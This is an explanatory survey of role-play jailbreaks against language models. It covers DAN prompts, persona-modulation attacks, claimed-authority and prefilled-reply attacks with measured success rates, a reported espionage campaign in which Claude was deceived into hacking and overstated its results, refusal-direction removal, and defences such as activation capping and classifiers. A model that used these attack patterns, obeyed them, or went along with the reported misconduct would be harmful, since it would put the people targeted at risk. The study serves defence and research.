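Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned that modest claim into mathematics. They treat a model as a probability distribution over text and divide it into a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

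P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read any prompt, and good training makes it small. Once the model has read a prompt *s*, the rules of conditional probability give a new weight:

weight of bad = α × P_bad(*s*) / [α × P_bad(*s*) + (1 − α) × P_good(*s*)]

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of the bad component after the prompt are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio P_bad(*s*) / P_good(*s*), which measures how much more probable the prompt is as the villain's text than as the good character's. The prompt changes the blend of the two components that the model's next sentence comes from, without changing the model's parameters.

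Suppose the villain starts with odds of 1 to 999, and each sentence in the prompt is three times as likely to come from the villain as from the good character, given the sentences before it. Each sentence then triples the villain's odds.

| Villain-like sentences | Odds of the villain | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 27 to 999 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 243 to 999 | 19.6% |
| 6 | 729 to 999 | 42.2% |
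| 7 | 2,187 to 999 | 68.6% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 999 | 98.3% |

The villain becomes more likely than not at the seventh sentence. If it starts out a thousand times rarer, at odds of 1 to 999,999, this takes only thirteen sentences. Reducing the villain's initial probability, α, therefore adds little protection, because each sentence of the prompt multiplies its odds.

The main theorem makes this general. Wolf and colleagues suppose that every sentence has a score for behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and that the bad component's average score is at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. They also suppose that each sentence drawn from the bad component raises the logarithm of the odds by more than β on average. Then some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ or lower, and the number of sentences it needs is at most about:

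(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In the illustration, β is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives about ten sentences.

The result also extends to three common protections. A developer can put fixed instructions to behave well before the conversation, and the attacker's text then has to grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own replies work against the attacker, since a refusal is much more typical of the good character. If every refusal in the illustration cut the odds to a third, one refusal would cancel one villainous sentence. The developer can also generate several answers and keep the best-behaved one, but this raises the number of sentences the attacker needs by only the logarithm of the number of answers, divided by β. If the developer chose from 100 answers, the attacker would need about four more sentences.

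Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract a bad component from a real model, so they made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy to be disagreeable. They then gave the original model longer and longer passages of the copy's text. The original became more like the copy, and its behaviour turned bad after about three sentences, as they had estimated. Starting with a standard passage meant to encourage good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence.

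The experiment also suggested a more precise version of the Waluigi effect, in which feedback training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that each villainous sentence raises the villain's odds by more. The estimated β was about five times larger for the chat model than for its base model. If training makes the villain in the illustration a thousand times rarer but raises the likelihood ratio from 3 to 9, the attacker still needs seven sentences. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture and tested only two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration.

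### Where real models may differ from the mixture

Any distribution can be divided into two components, but the theorem also requires the bad component to stay bad after any prompt and its sentences to keep distinguishing it from the good one. Real evidence often becomes repetitive. After nine threats, a tenth adds little information about who is speaking, so the odds may stop rising before the bad component dominates. Wolf and colleagues show that their result can still hold under some gradual weakening of the evidence, with a different formula for the prompt length.

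A bigger doubt is whether the mixture describes chat models. It treats the whole conversation as one document and a villainous sentence as evidence about whoever speaks next. But in chat training, often only the assistant's words count towards the score, so a model could learn that a user's villainous sentences are strong evidence about the user but not about the assistant. The Llama 2 experiment shows that a 2023 chat model had not fully learned this, but it leaves open whether later models can.

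The theorem also concerns only how bad the next sentence is. A rude or bigoted sentence is enough to satisfy it, and a model can write one without any harmful knowledge. The theorem does not cover systems that filter the model's output or adjust its internal activity while it runs. Wolf and colleagues recommend more work on controlling models while they run.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tried a method of this kind after looking for the default character inside three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

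The researchers listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. For each role they wrote five prompts and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model checked whether each answer was in character. For the answers that passed, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass along, and averaged them into one list per role. They did the same for the model answering as the default assistant. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis is a single number, which is higher when the model is more like the default assistant.

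Any two averages differ in some direction, so Lu and colleagues checked the Assistant Axis independently. They looked for the direction along which the roles differed most from one another, leaving out the default assistant. In all three models, this direction was similar to the Assistant Axis. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants were near one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were towards the other. When the researchers then added the default assistant, it was close to the reviewers' end.

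The axis also seems to exist before post-training. The base version of Gemma, given the same answers to read, organised the roles in almost the same way. When the researchers pushed the activations of two base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models completed phrases such as "My job is to" with more helpful occupations, such as therapist or consultant. This is good evidence that post-training selects from characters a model already has, though the researchers derived the axis from the post-trained versions.

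To see what moves a model along the axis, they had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions kept a model near the assistant end. It moved away when the user wrote about painful feelings, pressed it to describe its own inner experience, or asked it to write in a particular voice. A model's position depended mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position, which is further evidence against Nardo's one-way change.

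A character can be far from the assistant without being a villain. The angel and the demon were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. When the researchers artificially pushed models away from the assistant end, jailbreaks worked only slightly more often. The push also made the models stop identifying as AI. Qwen, told to act as an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. But models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Across many roles, a model's distance from that end correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered a harmful question in the next turn. Leaving the default character seems to make harmful behaviour possible, with the new character determining how likely it is.

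Lu and colleagues therefore tried to stop models from moving too far, with a method they call activation capping. At certain layers, it changes the activations *h* by this rule, where *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and the rule changes nothing. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds three units of *v* (taking *v* to have length 1) and raises the position to 5. The researchers set τ at roughly the position of an average assistant answer and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

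The researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play someone likely to comply. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced the number of harmful responses by nearly 60%. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen model still accepted the role of information broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

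A 60% cut is large for such a simple change, but from those starting rates it still leaves more than a quarter of the jailbreaks working. The researchers chose the layers and the value of τ by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the effect on new jailbreaks may be smaller. All three models were well behind the best of their time, and none was using step-by-step reasoning. The method offers little protection once an open-weight model is public, because anyone who runs it can leave out the cap.

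Lu and colleagues found that the cap caused no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved the scores. None of the tests involved writing fiction. Asking for a particular voice moves a model away from the assistant end, so a cap that keeps a model from acting as a villain might also make it worse at writing villains for a novelist.

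## Role-play jailbreaks: kinds, measured success and defences

Every role-play jailbreak involves some pretence. The user may pretend that the events are fictional, that the model is someone else, or that the user is someone else. A defence that works against one of these may do little against another.

### What the user pretends

In a fictional-scene jailbreak, the user asks for a story, script or game that contains the harmful content, perhaps as one character's explanation to another. The model is still the assistant, writing fiction on request, but an explanation that would work in real life is harmful even when a character gives it.

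A role-play jailbreak can assign the model a character without needing a plot. The user tells the model to answer as someone else, often someone who follows no rules, and then asks questions as usual. The character carries over from one question to the next, so a single prompt can affect a whole conversation.

In a claimed-role jailbreak, the user plays a part, such as an authorised security tester, a doctor or an employee of the model's developer, while the model remains the assistant. The claim may be true, and the model usually has no way to check it. A helpful assistant ought to help a real tester, so this kind of jailbreak does not need the model to take on a villainous character.

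People often combine these. A user might claim to work for the developer and then tell the model to act as a test version of itself with no rules.

Other attacks involve no pretence about people or events. An encoded request hides the harmful words in a cipher or computer code, and a machine-optimised string is near-gibberish found by computer search. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that a model will read while working for someone else. The user is therefore often the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. The cloud company Ubicloud tests for prompt injection separately from jailbreaks, by checking whether untrusted outside content can override a model's instructions. Some researchers use "prompt injection" more loosely, for any command to ignore earlier instructions, including one that the user types.

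Role-play becomes a jailbreak when the model supplies content its developers trained it to withhold, even if the user means no harm. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a pharmacist poisons a colleague, and the model describes the locked cabinet, the pharmacist's nerves and the colleague's last cup of tea. This isn't a jailbreak, because the developers did not train the model to withhold such scenes. If the novelist then asks for the drug, the dose and a way to fool the pathologist to make the scene more realistic, and the model supplies accurate details, this is a jailbreak. The novelist may not know that one has taken place, but anyone who reads the scene could use those details.

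One practical check is to remove the role-play frame and ask whether the model should answer the request that remains. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule to choose requests for one of the test sets in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They left out questions such as how to get a gun in order to shoot a crowd, because without the stated intention this is only a question about getting a gun. They kept requests for technical information that would be dangerous whatever reason the user gave.

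The check works less well for claimed roles, because a true claim about the user can make an answer appropriate, while a fictional frame never makes a working recipe safe. For example, a list of the weaknesses in a company's network is useful to the company's own tester but dangerous if a thief gets it.

### DAN and the prompts people shared

The best-known assigned character is DAN, short for "do anything now". People usually date it to December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. DAN prompts told ChatGPT repeatedly that it was now a character free of OpenAI's rules. Some gave the character tokens and took some away for each refusal. Some also told it to make up information when it had none, which made any instructions it gave less reliable.

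In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of jailbreaks that ordinary people were sharing. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days.

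The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 11 families with at least nine members each. DAN and its close copies formed one family. In another, ChatGPT had to play two characters, one giving normal answers and the other always opposing them. Prompts in a third family set the whole attack in a fictional world. Those in a fourth told ChatGPT that it was running in "developer mode", which is close to a claimed role because it borrows the developer's authority. So within about a year, users with no special training had found most of the forms of pretence that attackers use now.

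To measure how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each family and paired each with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They asked every combination five times, producing 107,250 samples. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, answered 68.5% of the time on average and 99.8% with the most effective prompt.

GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the time with no jailbreak, so the jailbreaks had less effect than the average suggests. The categories included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the policy restricted but the model often provided. For some of these questions, a jailbreak made an answer less likely. One prompt gave ChatGPT such a narrow character that it declined to write campaign emails because they were outside the character's interests.

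Shen and colleagues also mapped the prompts by meaning. Most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which asked ChatGPT to play a character. A filter that blocked prompts that looked like role-play would therefore also block harmless requests, such as those from novelists.

### Characters written by another model

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) chose characters to suit each question, whereas a DAN prompt always uses the same one. They listed 43 categories of harmful content that AI companies prohibited, such as disinformation campaigns, and had GPT-4 write one question for each. GPT-4 then invented five characters who would gladly answer that question and wrote, for each character, three prompts to get a model to adopt it.

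The researchers ran every prompt three times, which gave 45 answers per category and 1,935 per model. For comparison, they asked each question 20 times without a character. GPT-4 judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers without a character | Harmful answers with a character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

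The researchers developed the attack on GPT-4, and the same prompts worked on the other two models. Producing 45 answers took less than ten minutes and cost less than $3. The researchers estimated that a person would need one to four hours to build a successful attack of this kind by hand.

Some of the questions behind these figures were very mild. One asked how someone might spread their perspective widely, and the character assigned to answer it was an aggressive propagandist. With no character to play, GPT-4 could answer that question harmlessly, and such an answer counted towards the 99.77% that were not harmful. In cases like this, the character changed what the answer said rather than whether GPT-4 gave one, so the figures don't mean that GPT-4 went from refusing almost everything to answering almost half.

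The highest rates were for promoting xenophobia (96.30% across the three models), disinformation campaigns (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%). A model can write such text without any harmful knowledge, so the study is strong evidence that an assigned character can make a model's answers hateful or misleading, but weaker evidence that it can make the model reveal dangerous facts. Shah and colleagues did get GPT-4 to give instructions for making methamphetamine and a bomb after a person adjusted the prompts and continued the conversation, but they present these as individual examples, without a success rate.

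The true rates may also have been higher than those in the table. When the researchers checked 300 of GPT-4's judgements by hand, it had missed about a third of the harmful answers. The study used only one question per category, so another set of 43 questions might have given quite different results.

### How 2026 models hold up

All of those models are long out of date, but the same forms of pretence still work on some recent ones. In May 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI published a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, first asked it directly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every request. They then tried three attacks:

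| Attack | How it works | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | Simulates a developer's test mode with no restrictions | 100% | about 15 minutes |
| Claimed authority | Invents a user with special authorisation | 99.6% | about 45 minutes |
| Prefilled reply | Starts the model's reply with a fake safety check that approves the request | 99.6% | about 150 minutes |

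Success ranged from 98% to 100% across subjects. That range includes the prefilled reply, which is not role-play because it puts words into the model's answer without needing a character or a claim about the user. The two attacks that relied on a pretended situation were at least as successful as the prefilled reply and took less time.

The public jailbreak is the most worrying of the three. Someone wrote it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and it worked unchanged on the new model. Struppek and colleagues also report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that strong models lose little accuracy under role-play.

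Timm and colleagues then compared four closed models for FAR.AI in the summer of 2026. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, including stories and role-play, personas, false authority, encodings and follow-up messages. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that an experienced attacker put together. They called a combination a "universal" jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas.

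| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those whose components an expert chose. For the two models with no known universal jailbreak, FAR.AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker using the same random search would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

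The zero results are impressive, but they don't rule out many undiscovered attacks. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true proportion that work could still be as high as about 0.4%, or hundreds of thousands out of 100 million. A jailbreak that worked on half of the requests would also not count as universal. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, because these cost more to run, although such attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models.

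An answer counted as a success only if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, this method counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes. The human judges were not weapons experts, so they assessed whether an answer was specific and consistent, not whether it was correct.

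Because the tests combine role-play with many other techniques, the totals don't show how well role-play works alone. Cisco, which has run its own tests on 15 models, suggests that developers publish success rates for each family of attacks with every new release. That would make it easier to tell whether a model has got better at handling role-play or only at spotting ciphers.

### Claimed roles in real attacks

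Among forms of pretence, claimed roles have the best evidence of use in actual crimes. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had built a system in which Claude did most of the hacking, and they aimed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

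The operators got Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convincing it that it was helping with defensive testing. "The key was role-play," according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators also split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate to Claude because it could not see the rest. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

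This account comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, and it doesn't separate the effect of the false identity from that of splitting up the work. A model asked only to scan a server might help even if the user made no claim about who they were. But Anthropic is unlikely to exaggerate how easily people can deceive Claude, and later evidence from other sources supports its account.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of prompt logs that criminals and other hackers had left on computers. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the equipment. Other users described their targets as part of a hacking competition or a "bug bounty", a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Some users succeeded by giving the model a persona or approving all of its actions in advance, and some split their work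 across several sessions. The researchers did not find any sophisticated encoding.

One user asked for a tool to flood computers with traffic, supposedly to test protection on a home network. The model built a basic version and began to object only later, when the conversation made clear that the tool was controlling many other devices, including nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The user insisted that they were virtual machines, but the model kept objecting.

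In another case, a model told a user that sending an "account update" to people who had no account was close to phishing. The user replied that the addresses came from an old social network he had run. The model immediately accepted this, withdrew its objection, and made up an explanation for why the address lists' names seemed to belong to other companies.

Logs like these can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they come only from people careless enough to leave them behind, and others may have gone elsewhere after a model refused, before they built anything. The logs do show which methods were enough for attackers. Someone with a practical aim can stop at the first method that works, whereas researchers in laboratory tests look for any method that breaks a model. For many of these users, the first method that worked was a short lie about who they were.

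### Teaching a model to stay safe in character

The most direct defence is to collect role-play jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them, but it may learn to recognise those particular prompts rather than the harm in what they ask for. Shen and colleagues saw something like this when OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023. Of their 55 jailbreaks, 39 now worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still worked 47.7% of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised this to 85.7%. OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed, so the improvement may have come from a filter rather than training, but either way the protection depended heavily on the exact wording of the prompts.

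Training on more refusals also tends to make a model refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by using role-play as the defence. They had a language model write a detailed profile of an honest, kind and principled person, then had a model answer questions as that person would. They turned the answers into a wider range of scenes and fine-tuned other models on these scenes, together with a small number of jailbreak prompts paired with refusals.

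Most of the original questions came from surveys of personality and values. The researchers justify this with Bayes' rule, where *R* is a role, *Q* a question and *A* the answer:

P(*R* | *Q*, *A*) = P(*A* | *Q*, *R*) × P(*R*) / P(*A* | *Q*)

An answer is good evidence for a role if that role would probably give it and most other roles would not. A saint and a swindler would both name Paris as the capital of France, so that answer doesn't help a model infer which role to play. An answer about what to do with a lost wallet is better evidence, because the two would probably disagree.

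In tests on four base models and two instruction-tuned ones, this training generally protected better than ordinary refusal training against prefilled replies and unfamiliar jailbreaks, with fewer needless refusals. The gains were large on most of the base models but less consistent on the instruction-tuned ones, which matters because most developers would want to add such a defence to a model that already has some safety training.

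Jailbreaks are harder to defend against in games and companion apps, because their makers want a model to stay in character, sometimes as a villain, and dropping the character to refuse spoils the game. *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (Liao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which a model that follows its character more closely is often easier to jailbreak, especially if the character has bad traits.

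Their solution is to teach the model to refuse as the character would. One model plays the character, and another repeatedly tries to get harmful answers out of it. When the model playing the character fails, the system writes down a lesson in plain language, such as a general safety rule, a way for that particular villain to decline, or an example of a good reply. It later adds the relevant lessons to the prompt. A reply's score is its safety multiplied by its faithfulness to the character, so a zero for either gives zero overall.

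The method needs no retraining, so an app maker can use it with a closed model. On a standard role-play test, it raised the score of the Chinese model Kimi K2 from 24.6 to 35.4 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 23.4 to 35.6. It also raised Kimi K2's average refusal rate on two jailbreak tests from 62.5% to 78.3%. But those tests used requests disguised as ciphers and computer code, so they give only indirect evidence about whether a model playing a villain can resist a request made in character. The method adds text to every prompt and requires an extra step to choose the lessons.

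Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues tested as a way to keep a model near its usual assistant persona, has a similar aim. All of these defences are meant to preserve the model's judgement while it plays a role. A user who claims a role poses a different problem, because the model may judge well but rely on false information.

### Judging the text whatever the character

Another defence is a classifier, a separate program that filters requests or replies. Because the classifier isn't taking part in the role-play, it can block a reply that contains a working procedure for making a poison, whether or not the model wrote it in character.

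Early classifiers were not very good at stopping jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues tested three in 2023, and the best, from OpenAI, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks by only 9.1 percentage points. The other two reduced it by 3.0 and 1.9 points.

The best-defended products now have several layers of defence. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters for requests and replies, and monitors that check the model's written reasoning and internal activity, so that one layer may catch what another misses. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results in its tests to more than a year of investment in such defences. This is plausible, but the tests measured each product as a whole, so they can't separate the protection provided by the classifiers from that provided by the model's own refusals.

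Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some evidence from real use. It describes notable cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of copying a model's abilities, involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. But Fable 5 was available for only part of that time, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

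Claimed roles are also hard for a classifier to judge. An honest tester and a thief may send the same request and need the same reply, so a classifier can't tell them apart from the text. Splitting up the work makes this worse, since each piece may be harmless. In the 2025 spying operation, Anthropic eventually detected the attack from its sustained pattern of activity, after the operators had had time to launch it. It is therefore useful to look at many requests together as well as one at a time, but this may work too late to prevent some of the harm.

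Stricter filters can also hinder people defending against attacks. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in when the main commercial model it used refused to analyse the evidence. This delayed its response, according to a newsletter from Cisco Talos, which calls the problem a "safety penalty". If a developer relaxed the filter for anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, attackers would make the same claim. The developer could instead check users' identities before giving them fuller access, but this takes time and shuts out honest people who can't prove what they do.

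A classifier trained to flag usable instructions should allow the novelist's scene with the poisoned tea, but one trained to flag any mention of poisoning will stop the model from helping with a lot of crime fiction.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Access to a model can depend on these safeguards, as an episode in June 2026 showed. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department cited national security and barred foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the company's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic could not easily restrict access by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

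Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a possible "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a cybersecurity executive who had seen the research behind the order said the research was not aimed at offensive uses. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior government official said Anthropic had been reckless in dealing with the problems. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced by Willison (2026), and the company planned to begin restoring access the next day.

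There is no good public evidence that the reported bypass used role-play. The episode also does not conflict with FAR.AI's results in July, when Fable 5 withstood every combination. FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a subject area, and a narrow jailbreak may work on only a few kinds of request. It can still be serious if one of the requests it works on is dangerous enough.

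Anthropic could withdraw its two models because it still controlled access to them. Nobody could withdraw DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the same way, because people can keep running the copies they have downloaded.

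## Why a role-play frame weakens refusal

A story or an assigned character can change whether a model answers or refuses, though it gives the model no new harmful knowledge. The standard formula for feedback training helps explain how harmful answers can be very rare in ordinary conversation but common in a story.

### What feedback training does to an unwanted answer

In its standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback combines a reward for good answers with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Let π_ref(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the reference model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for that answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the model π with the highest value of:

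average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the drift as the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's answers.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. So *r* − β log(π/π_ref) must be the same for every answer to a given prompt, and solving for π gives:

π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*)

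Z(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential is never zero, so training makes an unwanted answer less likely but not impossible, as in the mixture model of personas.

When we compare two answers to the same prompt, Z(*x*) cancels out. If the "gap" is the reward for refusing minus the reward for the harmful answer, then:

odds of the harmful answer over a refusal = reference odds × exp(−gap/β)

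Suppose the reference model is four times as likely to answer a certain harmful request as to refuse it, and the reward for refusing is 8β higher than the reward for answering. After training, the odds of a harmful answer are 4 × e⁻⁸, a chance of about 1 in 750. If a user puts the same request in a story, and the reward covers such stories so poorly that the gap is only β, the odds are 4 × e⁻¹, or about 1.5 to 1. The chance of a harmful answer is then about 60%.

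A story can also change the reference odds. Once one character in a thriller has started explaining something to another, the text rarely stops for an apology, so the harmful continuation might be 20 times as likely as a refusal under the reference model.

| Gap in reward | Chance of a harmful answer, reference odds 4 to 1 | Chance of a harmful answer, reference odds 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8β | 0.13% | 0.67% |
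| 4β | 6.8% | 26.8% |
| 2β | 35.1% | 73.0% |
| 1β | 59.5% | 88.0% |

In this example, the smaller gap raises the chance of a harmful answer much more than the change in the reference odds does. More training of the same kind may not help. Widening the gap for plain requests from 8β to 12β would cut their chance of getting a harmful answer to about 1 in 40,000, but the story would work as well as before unless the extra reward also applied to stories.

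These numbers are invented. The formula gives what perfect training on a prompt would have produced, but a real model has to generalise from other prompts when it meets a kind that never came up in training. So the formula shows how a frame could weaken refusal, but we need experiments to find out whether it does.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, which correspond loosely to the two ways a story can change how likely a model is to refuse.

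The researchers called the first reason competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text well, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third. In one test, the prompt told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. Training had penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions like this, and in ordinary text a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the 32 requests. When the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", the rate was 6%, close to the 3% for requests sent alone. In another test, they banned the usual wording of refusals. GPT-4 then gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests, and to none when they reversed the rules.

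These comparisons are useful because the prompts in each pair had almost the same form. Telling the model how to begin its response jailbroke it only when that opening made a refusal unlikely to follow.

The second reason is mismatched generalisation, in which a model understands a request in a form that its safety training never included. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64. Its greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack than GPT-3.5, which gave harmful answers to only 3%, mostly because it could not read the code.

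Role-play jailbreaks can exploit both weaknesses. Wei and colleagues point out that the DAN prompt gives a model many instructions about playing the character and makes it start each answer with the character's name. They tested several role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website. The most effective, AIM, succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5, 75% with GPT-4 and 0% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On a further 317 requests, it succeeded 86% of the time with GPT-4 and never with Claude.

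Claude's result probably came from training aimed at role-play. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and it refused even a harmless request in the same frames. But Claude gave harmful answers to 84% of the requests when a prompt combined Base64, a forced opening and style rules. Its training had taught it to avoid a type of prompt, but not to recognise the same harm in other forms.

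How well a character description worked also depended on where it was placed. One villainous character never worked on GPT-4 when its description was in the user's message, but it worked on 53% of requests when the description was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that usually come from a developer. A company building its own product on a model can edit the system prompt, but ordinary chatbot users can't.

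Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data alone would not solve either problem, because the conflict between objectives is part of the training method and new abilities allow new forms of harmful request. They also argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter can't block a harmful request written in a code that only the model can decode.

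AIM combined role-play with other techniques, so its success rate doesn't measure the effect of the character alone. The companies kept the models' parameters private, so Wei and colleagues could test their explanations only through the models' replies. Researchers have since been able to look for the causes inside open-weight models.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after each instruction, where it is about to reply. They then subtracted the average for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones to get a direction, *r*. They did this at many layers and positions, and chose the direction that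 best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. To remove it, they subtracted the part of the activations *h* that lay along it, where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1:

*h* ← *h* − ⟨*h*, *r̂*⟩ *r̂*

The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the refusal direction was removed, and they refused harmless ones when it was added. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

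An equivalent change to the model's parameters removes the direction permanently. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, this attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on three Qwen models. With the same change, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without its usual system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so the change did not always cancel the effect of written safety instructions.

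The edited models kept almost all of their measured ability. For example, Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on a general knowledge test and from 91.2 to 90.8 on school mathematics. Scores on a test of resistance to common falsehoods fell by a few points, perhaps because some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

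The edit does not seem to turn the assistant into a villain either. In preliminary tests on Llama 3 8B, the edited model answered harmless requests almost exactly as before. When the researchers asked it which of five requests it should accept, it rejected the same three as the original model, including one for petrol bomb instructions. Its reasons made little sense, however. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a model can lose most of its refusals and keep its usual character.

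Arditi and colleagues also found the refusal direction in base models, where it distinguished harmful from harmless instructions much as it did in the chat models. They concluded that safety fine-tuning probably reuses something the model has already learned. This fits the evidence that post-training selects an assistant from characters the base model already has.

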